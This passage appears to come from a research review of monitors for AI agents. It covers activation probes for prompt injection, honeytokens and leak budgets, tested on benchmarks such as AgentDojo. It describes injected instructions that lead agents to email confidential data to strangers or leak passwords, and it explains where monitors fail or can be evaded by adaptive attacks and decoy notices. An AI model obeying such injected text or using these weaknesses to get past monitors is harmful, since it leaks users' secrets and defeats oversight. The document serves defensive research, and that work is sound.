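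To produce the rewritten attacks, another language model kept rewording the injected text until the agent obeyed it. One successful version disguised a command as a "pending action" in someone's contact details. The probe still detected these attacks almost perfectly, so wording that makes the agent obey an injection doesn't necessarily hide it from the probe. But the model didn't reword the text to evade the probe. Attacks that do target the probe are a harder test, and they matter more for any guarantee.

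The last test is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests. An instruction not to encode awareness of an attack is itself conspicuous, so adding it may have made the attacks easier to detect.

A probe on one model can also monitor another model's runs. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from the other models into Qwen3-8B, and the probe on Qwen3-8B's activations did about as well as probes on each model's own activations. As with GIF, a small open model could therefore stand in for a closed one, but this also suggests that the signal comes mostly from the transcript text.

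The timing of the probe matters more. On Qwen3-8B, the best probes scored 0.973 to 0.980 at the start of the model's turn, but the best score fell to 0.935 after the model had written its reasoning and to 0.794 after it had written the tool call. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar decline, to 0.712. A monitor that holds finished calls for checking should therefore use a score saved before the model began to write.

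### What a model encodes and what it does

If the activations reveal the attack so clearly, it may seem odd that the agent falls for it. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They took 634 points where Qwen3-8B had just read injected text and the probe had detected it, then had GPT-5.4 classify the model's written reasoning and its next action:

- In 30.9% of cases, the reasoning never considered the risk.
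- In 47.0%, it recognized the risk, but the model didn't defend itself successfully. Sometimes its next action advanced the attack.
- In 22.1%, it recognized the risk and the model acted safely.

Activations carried a signal that the model had read an injected instruction even before post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B without post-training scored 0.964 and 0.945. Dong and colleagues suggest that post-training fails to connect this signal to safe behavior.

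"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the probes detect. The researchers compared the probes' scores with how strongly each model endorsed 128 statements about its situation. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the best match for any model. If the probe mostly detects instructions, it isn't surprising that the model sometimes follows them.

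### Adding a warning to the reasoning

Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a defense. When the probability of exposure passes 0.5, the software writes the opening of the model's reasoning. This opening says the model has just seen untrusted content that may contain a side task, and that it must not carry out that task. The model continues reasoning from there. The defense stays on for the next three turns, so it would still be active when the takeover assistant was about to email the stranger.

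They tested it on eight of the hardest combinations, in the banking and travel environments, which the probe hadn't seen in training. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | No defense | Reminder after every tool result | Warning at every step | Warning when the probe fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
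| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |

The warning stops most of the attacks with or without the probe. The probe helps the model complete more ordinary tasks, because the model doesn't get a warning at every step. For Qwen3.5-27B, a plain reminder after each tool result did almost as well without access to activations.

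Some attacks succeeded even after the warning. In one run, a user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The model's reasoning covered only that task, and it found a suitable café, but it then emailed the answer to an address the user had never mentioned, as the injected text instructed. A warning only changes what the model is likely to do, and the model can still make the call unless software blocks it.

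### A probe that detected banners

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had already shown how a probe can get a nearly perfect score for the wrong reason. They studied a model that operates websites from screenshots, using 80 recorded web tasks, 20 of them for testing. In one kind of attack, a banner on the page contained malicious instructions, and a probe distinguished these pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

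They then replaced the banner's content, keeping its position, font and color, and had the same probe compare the new versions with the malicious one:

| Replacement banner | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Scrambled text | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Colored rectangle without text | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish the malicious banner from scrambled text, so its score of 0.998 mostly reflects its ability to detect banners with writing on them. The result for harmless instructions means the probe may still respond somewhat to meaning, but the researchers used only five such texts. The figure for scrambled text is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.327 to 0.647 from 20 test runs.

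Li and colleagues also hid instructions in text, either in a web page's underlying structure or in a tool's output. Their probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier scored 1.000 on both using only four numbers: the current step, the total number of steps, the prompt's length, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step.

The last number alone identifies every attack, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A real monitor has no clean version to compare with, so it couldn't use this classifier in place of the probe. A comparison with harmless text of roughly the same length is stronger evidence against the probes. They scored 0.355 and 0.362 on it, so they usually rated the harmless text as more suspicious than the attack.

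### More data and better comparisons

Dong and colleagues reply that small training sets encourage shortcuts. When they trained their probe on few examples, it did much better on its training data than on the strict test, but the gap narrowed as they added examples. This is good evidence that their probes trained on many examples don't depend on quirks of the training environments.

It doesn't rule out shortcuts that work in every environment. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found one when they trained probes on six open models using Dong and colleagues' method. Without activations, a classifier using seven numbers about the conversation's position and length scored between 0.91 and 0.98. Unlike Li and colleagues' classifier, it didn't need a clean version of the run. It worked because AgentDojo's injections arrive at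 predictable moments and usually make the tool's output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. In applications from their training data, the standard probes separated the two with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they do detect part of the injection itself. But they also flagged most harmless cases. The researchers then added clean twins and harmless look-alikes, labeled 0, to the training data. The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged in familiar applications at a threshold of 0.5.

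| What the agent has just read | Standard probe | Probe with matched examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% |
| The same tool output without the attack | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice formatted like the attack | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

Part of the improvement came from fitting the classifier differently, which alone cut false alarms on clean twins to 59%. The rest came from adding the matched examples, which raised the AUROC against clean twins to 0.98. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

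In new applications, the improved probe still raised few false alarms, but it detected only 58% of plain-text attacks at the 0.5 threshold. A company would do better to train the probe on its own agents' runs, including many with no attack.

The last row of the table is a problem for an office assistant, because people constantly give each other instructions by email. The problem matters less if an alarm only triggers a slower check instead of blocking something. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, and layered systems of this kind send only suspicious cases to a check that uses more compute.

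*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) also suggests that the original scores were too high. Gupta and Tembey, researchers at the security company Operant AI, put attacks and harmless texts into the same prompt template. Dong and colleagues' method then scored 0.836 on a Qwen model and 0.683 on a Gemma model. The test used single prompts instead of full agent runs, so it isn't a direct replication. On both models, the probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, even though its training labels didn't record whether attacks succeeded. A method that measures how far attention shifts away from the user's task did even better on successful attacks, scoring 0.949 and 0.887.

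### Half of a taint label

An exposure probe is relevant only to the integrity half of a FIDES label. FIDES marks every email from a stranger as untrusted, but the probe should flag only those that contain instructions for the agent, so the probe would interrupt less work.

But the attacker writes the text that the probe classifies, and a model can mistake that text for the user's. Ye and colleagues found that an attacker can make this mistake more likely by choosing where the text appears or by stating that what follows comes from the user. The attacker can't change a label that software attached to the email before the model read it.

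The probe does not indicate whether the agent has read confidential data, because its training label would be the same whether or not the assistant had opened the bid file. It would also miss accidental leaks, such as the coding assistant's. Combining the probe with a record of which confidential files the agent had opened would help detect thefts, but ordinary software would have to produce that record.

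### Could a probe recognize confidential text?

Nobody appears to have published a probe trained to recognize text derived from a confidential source. Several probes detect something related:

- Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, trained probes to judge whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate, given who receives it and on what terms. One scored up to 0.84 on a benchmark of privacy scenarios. As with injections, the signal didn't ensure good behavior, because one model disclosed private information in 42.5% of the researchers' role-play scenarios.
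- *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses activations to detect an intention to obtain or disclose information inappropriately, including over several turns of a conversation.
- Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in a model's instructions and asked for something else. Probes on Qwen3-8B read the PIN's first digit with 97.8% accuracy and averaged about 80% over all four digits.
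- Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, monitor activations for passwords and similar secrets leaving in encoded form, which is closer to detecting a leak than to tracing a source.

The PIN experiment shows that probes can read a secret from a model's activations while the model works on an unrelated task. But the probes learned to read digits without learning whether they were confidential, so they would presumably read a published four-digit number just as well.

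A probe meant to detect whether text came from a confidential source could not tell the bid file from a press release if both contained the same words and nothing else in the prompt distinguished them. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it reads, so they would be the same for both documents.

Software that already has the label could solve this by writing "confidential" beside the text in the prompt. A probe would be useful only for determining whether something the model writes later, such as a summary, derives from the labeled text. To test this, researchers could adapt Ye and colleagues' method by wrapping identical passages in "confidential" and "public" tags, having the model summarize them, and checking whether a probe can recover the tag from the activations as the model writes the summary.

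## Do activations reveal that an agent is about to leak data?

Activations give some warning, but not much more than the text does. On AgentDojo, probes can predict fairly well whether an agent that has read an injected instruction will obey it, especially if they are trained by comparing successful attacks with failed ones. A simple classifier that uses only the prompt does about as well. Another detector recognized attempts to extract passwords very accurately under controlled conditions, but the test did not include passwords sent in tool calls.

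### Reading an attack and obeying it

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that agents ignore most of the injected instructions they read. If an agent obeys 2% of injections, a perfect detector of whether it has read one would raise 50 alarms for every attack that would have worked, while a perfect detector of whether it is going to obey would raise one.

When nearly every attack works, a probe that detects injected text is hard to distinguish from one that detects whether the agent obeyed it. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate hijacked runs from normal ones in AgentDojo's banking tasks. For eight of nine open models, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the attacks hijacked these models in 82% to 100% of runs, so a probe that detected only the injected text would have scored nearly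 as well. Three of the models obeyed every attack, so there were no failed attacks to compare with the successful ones.

The probes also did worse closer to the tool call. On Qwen3-14B, AUROC fell from 0.993 where the injected text entered the context to 0.846 where the model committed to a call. This decline suggests that the probes mostly detect exposure, because Dong and colleagues' exposure probes declined in the same way.

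### Where to read the activations

Language models that generate text use causal masking, which means that each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes the resulting table of attention weights as lower-triangular, because every weight that would let a position draw on a later one is zero. The activation at position *i* therefore depends only on the first *i* tokens:

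*h*ᵢ = *f*(token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ)

Suppose a coding agent has a password near the start of its prompt and later opens a web page containing instructions to send the password out. The activations at the password's tokens are the same as if the page had been harmless, so no probe that reads only those tokens can detect the theft. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, therefore read the activations at the end of the prompt instead.

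In the theft of the bid price, the order is reversed. The assistant reads the stranger's email before it opens the bid file, so the activations at "$48.50" can reflect the stranger's instructions, but those at the email can't reflect the price. A monitor that handles both orders must read activations at a position after both texts, such as the last token before the model starts writing.

Software could in principle also repeat the password after the web page and read the activations at the second copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) shows that the activations at a second copy of a passage can reflect words that came after the first. But repeating the password would lengthen every prompt and give the model another copy to leak.

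### Comparing successful attacks with failed ones

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, measured exposure and commitment separately. Sinha combined 40 of AgentDojo's office tasks with six injected goals, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and added a clean version of each task. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote its next tool call, which the software recorded without running. This gave 280 cases:

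- In 141 unsafe cases, the model called a tool that the attacker wanted.
- In 99 cases, the model read the attack but didn't call such a tool.
- In 40 clean cases, there was no attack.

Sinha recorded activations from one layer at two points before the tool call, then trained a probe to separate unsafe cases from the rest. The probe distinguished failed attacks from clean cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its AUROC was only 0.672 for predicting which attacked cases would become unsafe. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, all 99 failed attacks and 18 of the 40 clean cases.

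Simple arithmetic suggests why. This was a centroid probe, which averages the activations in each class and checks which average a new activation is closer to. Suppose that reading an injection shifts the activations by *E*, and being about to obey shifts them by a further *C*. The unsafe average is then the clean average plus *E* + *C*. Of the 139 other cases, 99 also contain an injection, so their average is the clean average plus (99/139)*E*. The difference between the two classes is:

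*C* + (40/139)*E* ≈ *C* + 0.29*E*

If *E* is much larger than *C*, the probe mostly detects exposure. Removing the clean cases from the training data leaves only *C*. Real activations won't combine this simply, but the mix of training examples clearly affects what the probe detects.

When Sinha trained the same kind of probe only on attacked cases, its score rose from 0.672 to 0.763. A logistic probe, which fits a separate weight to each number in the activation, reached 0.853. About half of the total improvement came with the change of classifier.

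A text classifier that used no activations scored 0.855. It counted words and word pairs in the visible prompt and gave more weight to rarer ones. On user tasks outside the training data, the logistic probe averaged 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780, still nearly a tie.

Neither the logistic probe nor the text classifier is accurate enough to block calls by itself. To catch 90% of the unsafe calls, the probe would also flag 34% of the attacks that the model was going to ignore, and the classifier would flag 39%. Sinha didn't measure how often the retrained probes raise false alarms on ordinary work. A company would probably have to run an exposure detector first and use a commitment probe only on the cases the detector flags.

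Sinha repeated the experiment on two other open models. In this table, the first two score columns are for centroid probes trained as before, and the last two are for classifiers trained only on attacked cases. Where a cell has two scores, the second is for unfamiliar user tasks.

| Model | Exposure, original training | Commitment, original training | Commitment, logistic probe | Commitment, text classifier |
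| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 / 0.795 | 0.855 / 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 / 0.856 | 0.945 / 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 / 0.905 | 0.921 / 0.905 |

With the original training, the Mistral probe usually scored clean cases as more dangerous than failed attacks, yet it predicted commitment quite well. Only 40 of the 353 comparison cases in its training data were clean, so training did less to make the probe detect exposure.

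Sinha concludes that predicting commitment is hard mainly because of the choice of training examples, not because the signal is missing. The evidence is good on Qwen but weaker on OLMo. On OLMo, nearly all of the gain came with the logistic classifier, and retraining the centroid probe raised its score only from 0.785 to 0.792.

Sinha also suggests that training examples could explain why a probe used by Fomin and colleagues failed. The probe separated constructed examples perfectly but raised no alarm in any of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely. Sinha didn't rerun their data, so this is only a possible explanation.

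### New attacks and the model's own forecast

Sinha then tested the retrained monitors on four other attack wordings and on AgentDojo's travel tasks. The last row of the table gives Qwen's own estimate, based on the same text, of how likely it was to comply.

| Monitor | Original office cases | Other attack wordings | Travel tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid probe | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
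| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Text classifier | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Qwen's own forecast | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.641 |

The logistic probe did little better than guessing on the new wordings, while the cruder centroid probe still did well. But Sinha chose the centroid probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, and the travel test included only 15 unsafe cases. When Sinha combined the two new test sets, the centroid probe scored 0.724 and the text classifier 0.723.

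Qwen detected attacks in the office cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985) but predicted poorly whether it would follow them. A company that tested a language-model judge only on telling attacked prompts from clean ones could greatly overestimate how well it predicts leaks. Sinha tried this only with the 7-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might predict better.

Turning the activations into words didn't help much either. Sinha had a second model describe each activation, then trained a classifier on the descriptions. The classifier scored 0.570 on commitment, or 0.704 with three descriptions of each activation. In a task about a yoga class, one description included a savings balance that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

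### After the model writes the call

Once the call is visible, a rule that lists unsafe tools catches all 141 unsafe calls with no false alarms. This result is circular, because Sinha labeled a case unsafe if the call named one of those tools. An office assistant couldn't use such a rule for `send_mail`, because it would also block the Friday summary.

The label has the same limitation when Sinha uses it to train probes, because it covers the choice of tool but not the arguments. If an employee asks for an email and an attacker changes only the address, the assistant still calls `send_mail`. An email to the manager and one to the stranger therefore get the same label, so training doesn't teach the probe to distinguish them.

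### Is the model just about to use a tool?

A probe that seems to predict unsafe calls may instead predict that the model needs a tool or is about to call one.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks such as arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing code, with no attacker involved. They first made each model answer without tools and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Probes then predicted this label from the model's activations before it wrote anything, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

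A model may call a tool it doesn't need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without tools. Researchers can also predict whether a model will call a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did this for two reasoning models, with scores above 0.90, before the models had written any reasoning.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a single direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that controls whether the model calls a tool. They compared coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and averaged the difference in activations. They then rescaled this average vector for prompts about sending email. Adding it made the model start a tool call in every test prompt where it would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped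 every call the model would otherwise have made.

This could easily mislead someone building a leak detector. Suppose most clean training runs end in a written answer, while the successful attacks end in `send_mail`. A probe could separate them by detecting that a tool call is coming, and it would then raise an alarm even when the assistant only opened the mailbox. Comparing only attacked cases, as Sinha did, doesn't fully solve this, because every unsafe case ends in a tool call, while failed attacks may not.

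Requiring a tool call in both groups wouldn't be enough either. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) predicts which tool a request needs by comparing the request's activation with the average activation for each tool. A probe trained to detect leaks might therefore detect only that the agent is about to send an email, which would be useless for monitoring an assistant that routinely sends emails.

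*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains separate probes for whether the model needs a tool and how risky the next tool action is. However, an email to the lawyers and an email to the stranger could fall into the same risk category. A better test would use runs that all end in `send_mail` and differ only in whether the recipient is allowed to have the data.

### What activations can add

A model computes its activations from the prompt, using fixed weights. Let *O* be everything in the prompt, *A* the activations and *Y* whether the agent will obey the attack. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that:

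*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0

Once a monitor has the whole prompt, the activations contain no further information about what the agent will do, so a perfect text monitor would do at least as well as a perfect probe. Real monitors aren't perfect, so activations can still help if they make the useful information easier to extract.

Activations added almost nothing in that study's AgentDojo test, where the task was to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B would carry out an injected instruction it had just read. A text monitor that combined word statistics with forecasts from a larger model scored 0.786, an activation probe scored 0.803, and the two together scored 0.799. At a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, the text monitor and the probe each caught two of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and the combination caught one. Another probe, which used activations averaged across the whole prompt,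 scored 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases.

On new tasks, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate also produced rates of 19% to 20% for the main monitors. False alarms become more likely when an agent retries a task. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of raising one, ten attempts have a 40% chance of raising at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

When an agent is under attack, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty can predict incorrect tool calls better than a probe. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on normal AgentDojo runs to predict incorrect tool calls. When an attack tried to override the system instructions of Qwen2.5-14B, the probe scored 0.431, which is worse than guessing. The average entropy of the call's tokens, which measures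 how unsure the model was about each one, scored 0.758. Most differences in the other tests were not statistically significant.

That comparison somewhat favors entropy, because the software can calculate it only after the model has written the call, whereas the probe reads the activations beforehand. Bhandari and Lingthep also probed only the last layer. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes on middle layers could recognize kinds of tool-calling errors missing from their training data.

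The clearest practical advantage of using activations is low overhead. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, capturing them added no measurable delay to a single request. A probe can therefore serve as the first stage of a layered system, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also describes.

Sinha suggests that activations could also help when a monitor can't read the full text. For example, a company might not want its monitoring team to store employees' mail, for privacy reasons. But Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so storing activations instead of text may not keep the mail private.

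### Detecting stolen passwords

Chauhan and Revankar combined three monitors for passwords and other credentials in a model's context. The first reads activations from eight late layers at the end of the prompt. For each layer, it calculates how far the activation *z* is from the average for 500 harmless prompts:

deviation = √[(*z*₁ − *μ*₁)²/*σ*₁² + (*z*₂ − *μ*₂)²/*σ*₂² + …]

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each number in the activation across the harmless prompts. A small constant added to each variance keeps the calculation stable. A small neural network turns the eight deviations into one score.

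On Qwen2.5-7B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false alarm rate of 1.5%. The best detector that read the model's output had an AUROC of 0.90. The activation detector also kept working when attackers asked for the password in an encoded form, because it doesn't depend on what the output looks like.

Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled laboratory results, in which they knew where the credentials were. The test also separated harmless prompts from prompts that sought credentials, so it came closer to measuring whether the agent had received a request for credentials than whether it was committed to leaking them. A classifier trained on the prompts' text might have done just as well.

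### Fake passwords

The second monitor uses honeytokens, fake credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to send. If one appears in the model's output, something has gone wrong. Chauhan and Revankar generate the honeytokens with a statistical model of which characters follow each other in real credentials, so that an attacker can't easily recognize them as fake.

Suppose the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, and an attacker who can't distinguish them takes one at random. If the output scanner misses a leaked fake with probability *β*, the chance of detecting the theft is:

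P(detect) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) · (1 − *β*)

With eight fakes, two real credentials and a 5% miss rate, the chance is 8/10 × 0.95 = 0.76. Adding ten more fakes raises it to 18/20 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance stays below 0.95 however many fakes the company adds.

The formula fails if the attacker can identify the real credential. For example, a note identifying the password that opens the customer database would let an attacker avoid the fakes, and the chance of detection could fall close to zero. Encoding a stolen fake could also raise *β*.

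This method suits passwords better than the bid price. Software can give the real password to a tool without showing it to the model, so filling the context with fake passwords does little harm. But an assistant has to read the real price to answer questions about it, and several fake bid files could lead it to give the lawyers the wrong price.

### A running total of leaked bits

The third monitor looks for secrets that leave a little at a time. After each turn, a neural network compares the model's output with the true secret context and 16 alternatives, and tries to identify the true one. The turn's score is:

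score = log₂(17) − loss

If the output identifies the true context with certainty, the loss is zero and the score is log₂(17), or 4.09 bits. If the output doesn't help identify the context, the loss is 4.09 bits and the score is zero. The monitor adds up the scores and blocks the output when the total reaches a set budget.

No turn can add more than 4.09 bits to the monitor's running total, even if it reveals an entire password. A random 20-character password drawn from 64 characters contains 120 bits. With a budget of 10 bits, the monitor can't block anything before the third turn, so the researchers rely on the other two monitors to catch large, sudden leaks.

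In a test on 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little information, the running total detected 90% of the conversations, while a safety classifier that checked each turn separately detected 12%. The misses were mostly conversations where the attack came early and ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also start a new conversation to reset the total, unless the company stored it across sessions.

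The method estimates a lower bound on the information, so a low total doesn't prove that little has leaked. Counting the actions an observer can distinguish, as in the formula *n* · log₂ *k*, gives an upper limit for leaks through those choices.

### Passwords in tool calls

Chauhan and Revankar's study excludes credentials that an agent puts in structured tool-call arguments, such as the body of an email or a web address. The results therefore don't show whether the monitors would stop the thefts that matter most here. The researchers call this a severe blind spot and suggest checking the arguments before the call runs.

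This would be easiest with honeytokens, because a scanner can search an email's body for a fake password just as it searches a reply. The running total would need a network that can score tool calls, including those that reveal information only through which web page the agent opens.

The activation detector might still work, since it reads the prompt before the model writes a reply or a tool call. But agents often need real credentials to log in to a database or call another service. The detector would have to distinguish using a password from leaking it, even though the two tool calls might differ only in their destination.

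## What guarantees could an activation signal give?

At best, an activation probe gives an error rate that holds as long as new cases resemble its test cases. It can't prove that a secret stayed inside the organization. But a company can add a probe to a sound information flow policy without weakening the policy's guarantee against explicit flows, provided the probe can only block calls.

### From proofs to test scores

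The table lists the available guarantees roughly from strongest to weakest. The order is rough because neither noninterference nor explicit secrecy implies the other.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | Who or what can break it | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noninterference | Every pair of secret values | Correct labels and a complete list of what outsiders can observe | Someone who observes more than that, such as timing | Type-checked programs |
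| Explicit secrecy | Every secret value, for the commands each run executes | Correct labels and policy | An attacker who gets the agent to signal through its choice of calls | FIDES and similar label trackers |
| Local bound on information | Small nudges to one span, for one next token | A smooth enough model near that prompt | Secrets with very different possible values, or leaks spread over many tokens | GIF |
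| Statistical error rate | The average over future cases | Future cases that resemble the calibration cases | Anyone who can supply unusual cases | Probes and scanners with calibrated thresholds |
| Measured score | The test cases | Correct test labels | Any change in the model, the tasks or the attacks | Most published probes, injection detectors and model-based reviewers |

An error rate is only an average, whereas noninterference and explicit secrecy also cover inputs that an attacker designs.

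For their proofs, Costa and colleagues also assume that the model is deterministic, that attackers can't read its prompts and answers directly, and that the user's messages are trusted and public. Real models usually choose tokens partly at random, but this is probably harmless, because the proof should apply separately to each possible sequence of random numbers. The assumption about public messages matters more. If the employee types "$48.50" in her request, FIDES by default treats the price as public, so explicit secrecy doesn't protect it.

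An allowlist doesn't fit in the table because it limits where data can go, not which data.

A guarantee can also limit a probability for every input. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for models with narrow jobs, such as customer support bots. Its method, VALID, puts an upper limit on the probability that a model produces text outside its domain, even when an attacker writes the prompt. The paper reports tight limits with little increase in refusals.

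Nobody appears to have proved a bound like this for an activation probe. A domain certificate also wouldn't protect the bid price, because emails about the takeover are part of the assistant's job. The email to the stranger is a leak because of who receives it, and it could be just as on topic as the email to the lawyers.

### Calibrating false alarms

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that limits a monitor's false alarm rate. It works with any kind of score, including a probe's:

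1. Collect *n* harmless cases that the monitor didn't train on, and score them.
2. Choose the highest acceptable false alarm rate, *α*.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new case scores above the threshold.

With 99 harmless cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is the 95th score, counting from the lowest. If a new harmless case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5% chance.

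This argument doesn't depend on what the monitor detects. A random number generator calibrated this way would also have a 5% false alarm rate, and it would miss 95% of leaks.

The limit depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. An attacker can break this assumption by sending the company harmless notices that look like attacks. If each one raises a false alarm, employees may start to ignore the alarms.

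Ordinary changes in an agent's work can also invalidate a guarantee. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and an agent's prompt grows with every tool result. In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced nearly twice that rate on new tasks.

Calls within one session are related, so a company would do better to calibrate on whole sessions, using each session's highest score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, from the AI developer Reflection AI, takes this approach. It sets the threshold so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless conversations, however many tokens each contains.

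Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average over all harmless cases. If emails to lawyers make up 2% of a company's harmless calls, a probe could flag every one of them and still stay under the 5% limit.

This calibration also does not limit misses. A company could calibrate on a set of leaks instead, but that would limit the miss rate only for future leaks that resemble them, and attackers decide what their attacks look like. The method is more trustworthy for false alarms because the company's own employees produce most of its harmless cases.

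Chauhan and Revankar used conformal calibration to set the threshold for their honeytoken scanner. The scanner had perfect precision and recall on a small set of scenarios with and without calibration, so the test doesn't show how much calibration helps. They warn that the threshold still needs testing when conditions change.

### What a perfect test result leaves open

Suppose a probe catches every one of *n* leaks in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

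(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Catching all of 300 leaks puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% requires catching all of about 3,000. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

Test cases are often less independent than they look. If engineers make 300 cases by rewording ten attacks 30 times each, they may have little more information than ten independent tests would give, and a perfect score on ten independent tests is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. When Sinha resampled individual cases, the AUROC of the logistic commitment probe fell between 0.799 and 0.897. Resampling whole user tasks, which kept related cases together, widened the range to between 0.767 and 0.920.

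The calculation also assumes that future leaks resemble the test cases, but attackers can search for leaks that the probe misses. Attackers who target activation detectors have defeated some of them, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its improvements don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### A hundred leaks in a million calls

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are leaks. A monitor that catches 95% of leaks and has a 1% false alarm rate would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate helps far more than catching the last five leaks:

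| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

To show at 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 independent harmless calls with no false alarms. That is practical because harmless calls are plentiful. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, it would need to catch 60 out of 60 leaks. It would have to stage those leaks, since it doesn't know about the real ones it missed.

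A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real leaks that the monitor flags and 1% of the false alarms, the company would be left with about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. A linear probe scores every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. The probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate language-model classifier than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes it useful to combine the probe with a classifier.

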